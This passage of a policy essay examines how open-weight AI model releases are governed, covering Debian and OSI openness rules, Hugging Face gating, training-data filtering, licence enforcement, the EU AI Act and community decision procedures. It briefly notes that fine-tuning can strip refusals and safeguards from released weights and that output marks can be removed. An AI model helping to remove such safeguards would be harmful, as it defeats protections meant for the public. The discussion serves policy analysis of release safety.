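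A strict data rule would therefore leave a project like Debian with useful models, but not the best ones. Judging by Comma and Instella-MoE, models with published data perform nearly as well as others of the same size. The rule would exclude the best models because the groups with the most computing power don't publish their data. A rule adopted by volunteers is unlikely to change that, since Moonshot and Mistral can reach their users without Debian.

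Which models pass also depends a lot on how strict the rule is. Olmo 3 and Apertus pass if outsiders only need to be able to get the data. They probably fail if every document must have a free licence, as Thorsten Glaser proposed for Debian, because much of their data is text from the web. Only the Comma models clearly pass Glaser's version. That rule would limit Debian to models with seven billion weights, which did well for their size in 2025 but are far behind models people can download elsewhere.

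### What Hugging Face will host

A model with a perfect licence and fully published data can still be dangerous. Debian and OSI mostly don't address that danger, so Hugging Face's own rules matter more. Its content policy forbids illegal material, harassment, malicious code, and sexual content involving minors or made without the subject's consent. Users can report a model, and staff can ask its owner to change the page, add a warning or restrict access, or they can disable the model themselves. The company had no settled routine for this in 2022, when it defended GPT-4chan and then blocked it within days.

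These rules mainly cover a model's purpose and the contents of its page. They are harder to apply to a general-purpose model that is good at something dangerous, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Hugging Face hosts and which does very well on a hacking test.

Publishers can also gate a model, which means people must accept conditions, and sometimes share contact details, before downloading it. Publishers may approve requests automatically or one at a time. Meta's Llama models are the best-known gated models. Apertus 1.5 also has a gate, which records each person's agreement to the model's acceptable-use policy. Among the popular models that Longpre and colleagues studied, gated ones had no measurable share of downloads up to 2022 and about 3.6 per cent in 2025.

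Gates give the publisher a list of names, which might deter some people and would help in an investigation. But they control only the publisher's own copy. Volunteer groups and small companies take popular models, compress them to run on ordinary computers, and publish the result under their own names. Longpre and colleagues found that three such groups accounted for over 22 per cent of recent downloads. If the licence is Apache 2.0, as with Apertus, anyone who gets through the gate may legally upload the model to a site without one.

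Removal has the same weakness, because deleting a file stops new downloads from that page but doesn't affect copies people already have. After Books3 was taken down in 2023, the models that companies had trained on it still existed.

Mistral instead opened a preview on 6 October 2026 and held back the weights for about three weeks while developers, security experts and government authorities tested the model. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Mistral trained the model further during those weeks, which raised its scores on coding and cyber defence. A delay like this lets defenders find weaknesses in their own systems before the weights are public, and gives the publisher a last chance to call off the release.

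### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Developers usually make a model refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning it. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune it again to remove the refusals, often with little time or money. For their 2025 study *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute instead removed text about dangerous biology from the training data, so that the model would never learn it.

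They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on the filtered data and some on the full collection. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by the usual methods applied after training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

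The study also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt or let the model search for it. Filtering removes knowledge but not the ability to read and reason, so it hinders people most when they can't find or recognise the right documents. The models were small, and the tests measured knowledge related to biological weapons, not whether anyone could make one. Still, EleutherAI could apply this safeguard without restricting anyone's use of the model, and so without breaking point 6 of the open-source definitions.

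Moonshot did something similar for hacking. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data before release, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so the change removed about a sixth of the improvement, and the released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

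The smaller effect isn't surprising, because facts about a particular virus appear in a limited number of documents, while writing a program that attacks a computer relies on the same skills as ordinary programming, which Moonshot was trying hard to improve. Kimi K3.1 Pro also started from the existing Kimi K3, so Moonshot could change only what the model learned in later training. Because Kimi K3 is open-weight, a group with enough computing power could repeat that training with the cyberattack material included.

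Filtering training data is in tension with being fully open about it. OSAID requires developers to publish their filtering code, and anyone could run a filter for dangerous biology in reverse to find the most relevant documents. Most of those documents were already on the web, so the extra risk is probably small for ordinary text, but it would be larger if a developer used private or unusually sensitive sources. OSAID makes no exception for this risk.

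### Why use restrictions are hard to enforce

Chae and colleagues explain why a publisher who relies on an acceptable-use policy may have little legal protection. An open-source licence gives people permission they would otherwise lack, so it works even if they never formally agree to it. A policy that restricts what they can do generally requires their agreement, or at least clear notice, and US courts have been sceptical of terms that a website only links to. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2 per cent of the 500 most-downloaded models, but neither the models' pages nor their licences mention it.

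Most Qwen models also have an Apache 2.0 licence, and Chae and colleagues think the licence would often override a separate policy that contradicts it. Apertus has the same combination of licence and policy, but its gate requires each person to agree to the policy. Someone who gets the model from another source receives only the Apache licence and hasn't agreed to the policy.

Putting the restrictions into the licence itself, as BigScience did with BLOOM, avoids this contradiction. But such a licence depends partly on copyright, and Chae and colleagues think copyright probably doesn't cover weights, since a protected work must have a human author. If they are right, a publisher could enforce the restrictions only as a contract with people who had accepted them.

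Publishers of open weights also have trouble finding out how people use their models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can look at what customers ask and close an account, but a publisher of weights sees only the download. McDuff and colleagues note that existing tools can detect that a program contains a restricted model but usually can't tell what people do with it. They suggest marking a model or its output so that investigators can trace it. This might help when harmful output becomes public, but a determined user could try to remove the marks.

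Restrictions also tend to disappear as people build on a model. In 2026, Jewitt and colleagues traced GitHub applications that used models with use-restricted licences and found that only 4.2 per cent had a licence of that kind themselves. Of 321 licensed applications that used BigCode's StarCoder, 314 had dropped its use restrictions.

Those figures probably overstate the number of violations. Many applications download the model from Hugging Face when they run instead of including a copy. The developer's MIT licence then covers only the developer's own code, and the model keeps its original terms. The researchers also compared labels without reading each project's documents, so they could have missed restrictions passed on in another file. But a person who installs such an application sees a permissive licence and may never visit the model's page to learn that BigCode forbids certain uses.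 In that case the restrictions can't influence what the person does, whether or not a court would enforce them.

### The EU's legal minimum

The EU's AI Act now sets some requirements that no volunteer project could impose. Since August 2025, companies that put new general-purpose models on the EU market have had to publish a summary of their training content and adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The European Commission's template for the summary covers the main public datasets, the kinds of private and licensed data, and the web domains the company collected the most material from.

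The EU's summary is mainly meant to help authors and publishers find out whether someone used their work. OSAID requires much more detail, enough to build an equivalent system. A company could therefore complete the EU's template honestly and still fail OSI's test. But the EU can fine a company that publishes nothing, while OSI can only criticize it.

Open-source models are partly exempt. If a maker releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights and information about the model's design and use, it doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation that others must keep for regulators and for companies that build on their models. It still has to publish the training summary and follow a copyright policy. Apertus 1.5 came with a summary on the Commission's template and a document on its transparency and copyright policies, so a publicly funded team can produce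 the required documents.

The Act doesn't require an open-source model to come with its data or training code, so its standard is looser than OSI's on this point. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that allow only research or non-commercial use but, unlike OSI, accept narrow, proportionate limits on uses that would seriously threaten public safety or fundamental rights. A carefully written RAIL licence might therefore qualify as open source under the Act.

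The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Mistral Large 4 has probably passed that threshold. It trained for about two months on 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell processors, each capable of roughly 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second at the precision commonly used for training. Even at a third of that speed, the total would be about 1.7 × 10^25 operations. Companies above the threshold must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, whatever licence they choose.

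## What carries over to decisions on releasing AI models

Communities have settled their disputes about AI in very different ways, and some of their procedures could help people decide whether to release a model. The table compares eight cases.

| Body and subject | Who could propose | Who decided | Threshold | What dissenters could do | Outcome and enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debian, model weights, 2025 | Any developer with five sponsors | Nobody, because the proposer withdrew | Never tested | Write rival texts | No rule; archive reviewers judge each package |
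| Debian, AI tools, 2026 | Any developer with five sponsors | 425 voters out of 1,045 developers | A majority over "None of the above" (three to one for a ban in the Social Contract), then a win over the other texts | Add a rival text, vote against, resign | Few new duties; Debian trusts contributors |
| OSI, definition of open source AI | Staff drafted; volunteers commented | The board | Vote of the directors; all nine present approved | Comment, or stand in an advisory election | OSAID 1.0; OSI can only criticise misuse of the term |
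| Apache, AI-generated work | The legal committee drafted | The legal committee | No vote of the members | Argue on the legal mailing list | Conditions on contributions; contributors' signed promise |
| Fedora, AI assistance | The council drafted; anyone could comment | The council's eight members | Three in favour, none against | Comment; any council member could block | Some compulsory disclosure; contributors' honesty |
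| BigScience, BLOOM's licence | Participants in working groups | Working groups, with the final say at Hugging Face | Consensus | Comment or leave | Use restrictions; no legal entity to enforce them |
| BigCode, StarCoder | Participants in working groups | Working groups, then a steering committee | Consensus, with the committee breaking ties | Programmers could withdraw their code | Use restrictions in the licence |
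| Hugging Face, GPT-4chan | Any user could complain | The company's staff | None | Argue on the model's page | Blocked downloads, on its own site only |

The volunteers who built models had less power than their open working groups suggest. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects, reports that only Hugging Face dealt with the administrators of BigScience's supercomputer, and that the company's chief science officer had the final say. BigCode let anyone join a working group, but ServiceNow and Hugging Face led the steering committee that broke ties. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes and de Vries, 2023) describes the project's arrangements so that later projects can learn from them.

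### Who sets the agenda

Before its working groups voted, OSI's board had fixed the deadline and insisted that some existing systems qualify. Debian's leaders have less control over the agenda, because any developer with five sponsors can add an option to the ballot. In 2026 a proposed ban on AI tools attracted seven alternatives, and one of them won.

In a company, whoever picks the launch date has much the same power as OSI's board. Reviewers who receive a finished model a week before launch can argue about the licence but can do little about anything else. They would have more influence if, like Debian's developers, they could propose their own options, such as a delay or a release to a few researchers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered approach to releasing weights, based on demonstrated safety and the risks in context.

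Debian's ballots always include "None of the above", so a proposal passes only if voters prefer it to doing nothing. A release committee that applied this rule to an AI model would have to show that releasing the weights was better than keeping them private. Companies with competitors and a launch date are more likely to assume they will release the model and ask reviewers for a reason not to.

Postponement also has different consequences for a company than it had for Debian. When Mo Zhou withdrew his resolution in 2025, Debian kept shipping what it had shipped before, and he could try again. A company that postpones a model may lose customers, but it can still release the model later. If it releases the weights too early, it can't get them back, so the argument for waiting until people are ready is stronger for a model than it was for Debian's rule.

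### Votes, committees and vetoes

Votes are slow, and even Debian seldom used them in its early years. An EleutherAI developer told Linåker and colleagues that BigScience's committees also took a lot of work and time, because guiding dozens of people is "not really about finding agreement. It is about finding compromise." EleutherAI listens to its community, but its core team makes the final decisions about its two main software libraries, since thousands of people depend on them.

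A committee seems better suited than a vote of the whole community to deciding on a release, because its members can read confidential test results that would be unsafe to send to a thousand voters. The difficulty is choosing how many committee votes a release should need. At Apache, one person with a technical reason can block a change to the code, but nobody can veto a release. This makes sense for ordinary software, because developers can fix a bad release in the next version. These rules are the wrong way round for a dangerous model, because nobody can undo its release.

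Fedora's rule, under which a single council member can block a policy, fits that situation better. Its weakness is that one stubborn person could stop everything, a risk Fedora reduces by making objectors explain themselves in person. A release committee could do the same, and let the objector name the test or safeguard that would change their mind.

Publishing the votes lets outsiders check the count, as the critic who found OSI's counting mistake did. A release committee could protect its members by publishing their ballots under codes instead of names, as Debian does. But a recount shows only whether the committee added up the votes correctly. To judge the decision itself, outsiders would also need the test results, and some of those would be unsafe to publish, such as the prompts that made a model explain how to cause harm.

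### Ostrom's principles

In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that people who share a resource will ruin it, because each gains from taking more while everyone bears the loss. Elinor Ostrom showed that many communities avoid this. She studied irrigation systems, fisheries and forests that people had managed for generations, and identified eight principles that the lasting ones tended to share. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses them to classify AI projects. The table applies the principles to Debian and to a model that anyone can download.

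| Ostrom's principle | Debian | A freely downloadable model |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | A defined archive and a list of developers | A defined file, but anyone may use it |
| Rules suit local conditions, and people who take also contribute | Developers who set the rules also do the work | Most users contribute nothing |
| Most people affected by the rules can help change them | Developers can; users can't | The publisher sets the terms |
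| Monitors answer to the community | An elected leader appoints the archive's reviewers | Nobody can see private use |
| Penalties grow with the offence | Bug reports first, removal of a package later | Mostly a request or a takedown |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Mailing lists and a technical committee | Comments on the model's page |
| Governments respect the right to organise | Yes | Partly; EU law has its own test of openness |
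| Larger systems have several layers of governance | Teams, delegates and the whole project | No shared layer above the publisher |

Garrido-Merchán argues that open weights are necessary for a governed commons but not sufficient, since one company may still control the data and computing power. He names BLOOM as the clearest example of an openly built model and rates it strong on boundaries, monitoring and collective choice. The rating for collective choice seems generous, since Linåker and colleagues found that Hugging Face had the final say.

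Applying Ostrom's work to model weights raises a more basic difficulty. Members of a fishing village have a reason to enforce catch limits because they go hungry if the village overfishes, but copying a model does not deplete it. Garrido-Merchán answers that the labor of hosting, documenting and defending an open resource can run out even if the resource can't. This is true and helps explain why projects like BigScience wind down. But when someone misuses a model, the victim is usually outside the community. Ostrom's principles are therefore a better guide to keeping a model project going than to deciding whether its model is too dangerous to release.

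*A Practical Framework for Applying Ostrom's Principles to Data Commons Governance* reports that practitioners wanted to apply the principles but found it difficult, so it adds questions to each principle for a community to discuss.

### How Debian limited its leaders

O'Mahony and Ferraro, in *The Emergence of Governance in an Open Source Community* (2007), followed Debian from 1993 to 2006, using 48 interviews, 17,317 mailing-list messages and leadership candidates' platforms. Debian's founder and his chosen successor had no formal limits on their power. When the successor began calling himself president and reorganising the project, developers pressed him to withdraw from its first leadership election. He recalled that a leader had to go where people would follow, or "they would just walk off". In 1998 the developers adopted a constitution, which 357 of them ratified.

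The constitution gave the leader real authority but limited it. The leader must follow the developers' consensus, has no special power over the code, can be voted out, and shares authority with a technical committee that needs a three-quarters majority to overrule a developer. Developers used general resolutions only five times in eight years. In 2006 some of them tried and failed to remove the leader by resolution, and O'Mahony and Ferraro see their use of the constitution as a sign of stability.

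O'Mahony and Ferraro also tested who became a leader, using data on 815 developers in 2003. Maintaining more packages didn't raise a developer's odds of being on the leadership team, but each additional developer they had met in person raised those odds by about 6 per cent. The team in the data had only about eight members, so the estimate is rough. Still, it gives some support to people who worry about decisions being made at conferences, such as Branden Robinson, who asked Zhou to keep the debate about training data on the mailing lists.

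The paper warns that Debian is one extreme case, which shows only that such a system is possible. Debian's volunteers could leave at any time and take the code with them, which gave its leaders a reason to accept limits. Antoine Le Gonidec did leave after the 2026 vote. Executives at AI companies lack that reason, because their employees can resign but can't take the weights or the computers.

The right to fork a project, meaning to copy it and continue it separately, has different effects for models than for software. In software, it puts pressure on leaders because unhappy contributors can set up a rival version. Anyone can do the same with a released model, but they can also fine-tune the safeguards away, so the community loses control over how people use the model.

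### Whether community norms can bind companies

People who think community norms can influence AI companies point to the value of the open-source label, volunteers' role in distribution and the law. Researchers use OSI's definition, OSAID. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) advises social scientists to start with open models, and uses OSAID to explain why releasing weights alone does not make a model open source. EU law also requires less paperwork for open-source models, although it defines them more loosely than OSI does.

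The "open" label doesn't reliably show that a model follows open-source principles. In Tarkowski's *Data Governance in Open Source AI* (2025), OSI describes itself as the globally recognised authority on the term "open source", while its co-publisher, Open Future, acknowledges that many models labelled "open" don't comply with the principles behind it.

Volunteers have considerable power over how models are distributed. Longpre and colleagues looked at downloads from August 2024 to August 2025 of models less than a year old. Unaffiliated users had published the models behind 33.8 per cent of these downloads, and international or online groups another 23.8 per cent. Many of them compress or adapt companies' models for ordinary computers, so they could make a dangerous model harder to use by refusing to convert it. But they would all have to refuse, because one person is enough to convert it.

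Norms also spread by copying. On its 2026 ballot, Debian credits the rules of the Linux distribution Gentoo and the code-hosting site Codeberg as sources for the proposed ban, and those of the GCC compiler and the Rust programming language as the inspiration for another text. These communities borrowed from each other, so the examples are weak evidence about companies. BigCode came closer to reaching companies. According to the OECD's catalogue, it tested its licence against commercial contracts and then let companies express the use restrictions in their own legal wording. But most of the applications that researchers later found using BigCode's StarCoder model showed no sign of those restrictions.

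#### The Qt case

During Debian's 2025 debate about training data, the developer Charles Plessy wrote, "There are battles we can win," and cited Debian's role in changing the licence of Qt in 2000, which he said was well recognised.

Qt is a library for building windows, buttons and menus. The Norwegian company Trolltech sold it to makers of proprietary software and gave it away to free-software projects, on condition that they passed it on unchanged. Volunteers used it to build KDE, a desktop for Linux, which they released under the GPL. In October 1998 Debian (1998) announced that it would stop distributing KDE's ready-to-run programs. The GPL requires that people be able to modify all of a combined program, which Trolltech's terms didn't allow for Qt, so Debian concluded that it had no right to distribute the two together.

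Debian suggested two solutions. KDE's authors could add a sentence to their licence permitting the combination, or stop depending on Qt, perhaps by using Harmony, a volunteer project to write a free replacement. According to KDE's own history, Harmony made rapid progress before Trolltech changed Qt's licence, which made the project unnecessary.

Trolltech gave way in stages. In June 1998, before Debian's announcement, it had agreed with KDE to set up a foundation with two board members from each side. If Trolltech went 12 months without releasing a new free version of Qt, the last one would automatically come under the permissive BSD licence. Trolltech then wrote a new open-source licence, the QPL, but Debian and the Free Software Foundation said the QPL still conflicted with the GPL. *The KDE/Qt License History*, written from KDE's side, says that Trolltech talked to both organisations and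 found that only the GPL or its weaker variant, the LGPL, would satisfy everyone. In September 2000 Trolltech announced that Qt 2.2 would be available under the GPL. Numanee (2000), a Debian user, hoped in *Qt, now also GPL!* that Debian would now accept KDE.

Trolltech explained the decision differently. In *Trolltech's Eirik Eng and KDE's Matthias Ettrich on Qt and the GPL*, Eng and Ettrich wrote that the company had grown fivefold and no longer feared that rival versions would split Qt's users. They also wanted to follow projects such as Mozilla in adopting the GPL, and the Free Software Foundation had persuaded them that the license would stop people from using Qt in closed programs for free. They did not mention Debian. Trolltech had also been under pressure from various critics. In *Qt and the GPL* (2000), a mailing-list exchange, one participant said Trolltech had rudely rejected a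 similar idea that June, and another complained that people attacked the company every time it made a concession.

Debian was probably one of several causes of Trolltech's decision to release Qt under the GPL. It had identified a specific legal conflict, refused to ignore it and explained how to resolve it. But the change cost Trolltech little. Kozak reported in *Trolltech Offers Qt Under the GPL* that companies that wanted to write closed software still had to buy a licence, so the GPL protected Trolltech's income.

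An AI company that published its training data would give up much more than Trolltech did, because it would help competitors and expose itself to lawsuits. Trolltech also needed the goodwill of the volunteers who were making its product famous, while Moonshot and Mistral can reach users through Hugging Face. Debian could rely on copyright law in 1998, but its developers now disagree about whether its guidelines require training data at all. The precedent is more encouraging for small models. Plessy thought the free-software community could find a way to host the data for the models already in Debian if it cared enough, and suggested giving those packages extra time to comply.

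### The case against relying on communities

The most obvious objection is that companies, not volunteers, decide on the most important releases. In the company-led projects that Linåker and colleagues studied, such as Meta's Llama, staff made the decisions and outsiders could only make requests. Internet Policy Review's *AI as commons* also warns that volunteers built much of the internet's infrastructure and large companies took most of the profit.

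The same article replies that communities can already run useful AI systems on modest equipment. They can, but training a strong model still takes far more money than volunteers have. A better reply is that a company could adopt a community's procedures and still make the decision itself. It could publish its criteria, let reviewers propose alternatives and record objections. But nothing would force it to do so, and it could drop the procedures as soon as a launch was at stake.

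The next objection is that an open-weight release can't be reversed. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that this makes the checks beforehand more important. It cites OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model the company released in August 2025. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological threats, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model. The best models, open and closed, were within five points of the estimated score of human experts.

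Defenders of open release answer that a new model should be compared with what people can already get. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well on OpenAI's test, so gpt-oss-120b may have added little risk. Garrido-Merchán cites a 2024 paper in which Sayash Kapoor and colleagues found little evidence that open weights add to the most commonly cited kinds of misuse, though open-weight models have become much more capable since then. Comparing a model with those already available is a reasonable way to judge one release, but it works badly for a series of them. Each new model becomes the baseline for the next, so each can seem to add little risk while the total grows and nobody decides how much is acceptable.

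People harmed by a model have no vote in any of the procedures in the first table. Only developers can vote in Debian, and OSI found only two organisations to endorse its definition on behalf of people affected by AI. Under Ostrom's third principle, those people would have a part in changing the rules. Defenders of the current procedures can fairly reply that the people harmed have no vote inside AI companies either, and that elected governments are supposed to represent them.

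Communities could give the people their releases affect more say than they have so far. BigCode gave programmers outside the project a right to withdraw their code. The CARE principles for Indigenous data, which Garrido-Merchán discusses, go further by saying that a people should collectively control data about itself, even if that means less openness. A similar rule for model releases might give patient groups or targets of harassment a formal right to object before publication. It would be much harder to choose who speaks for everyone a general-purpose model might harm.

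Finally, open-source rules forbid restrictions on use. A community that thinks a model is safe for translation but dangerous for writing malware can't write that distinction into an open-source licence. The usual reply is that openness doesn't oblige anyone to publish. Debian can refuse a file on ethical grounds, and EleutherAI has shown that developers can leave some dangerous knowledge out of training without restricting users. Both measures have to come before publication, because an open-source licence doesn't let the maker control how the model is used afterwards. The maker therefore has to decide whether it would be acceptable for anyone who might download the model to have it.
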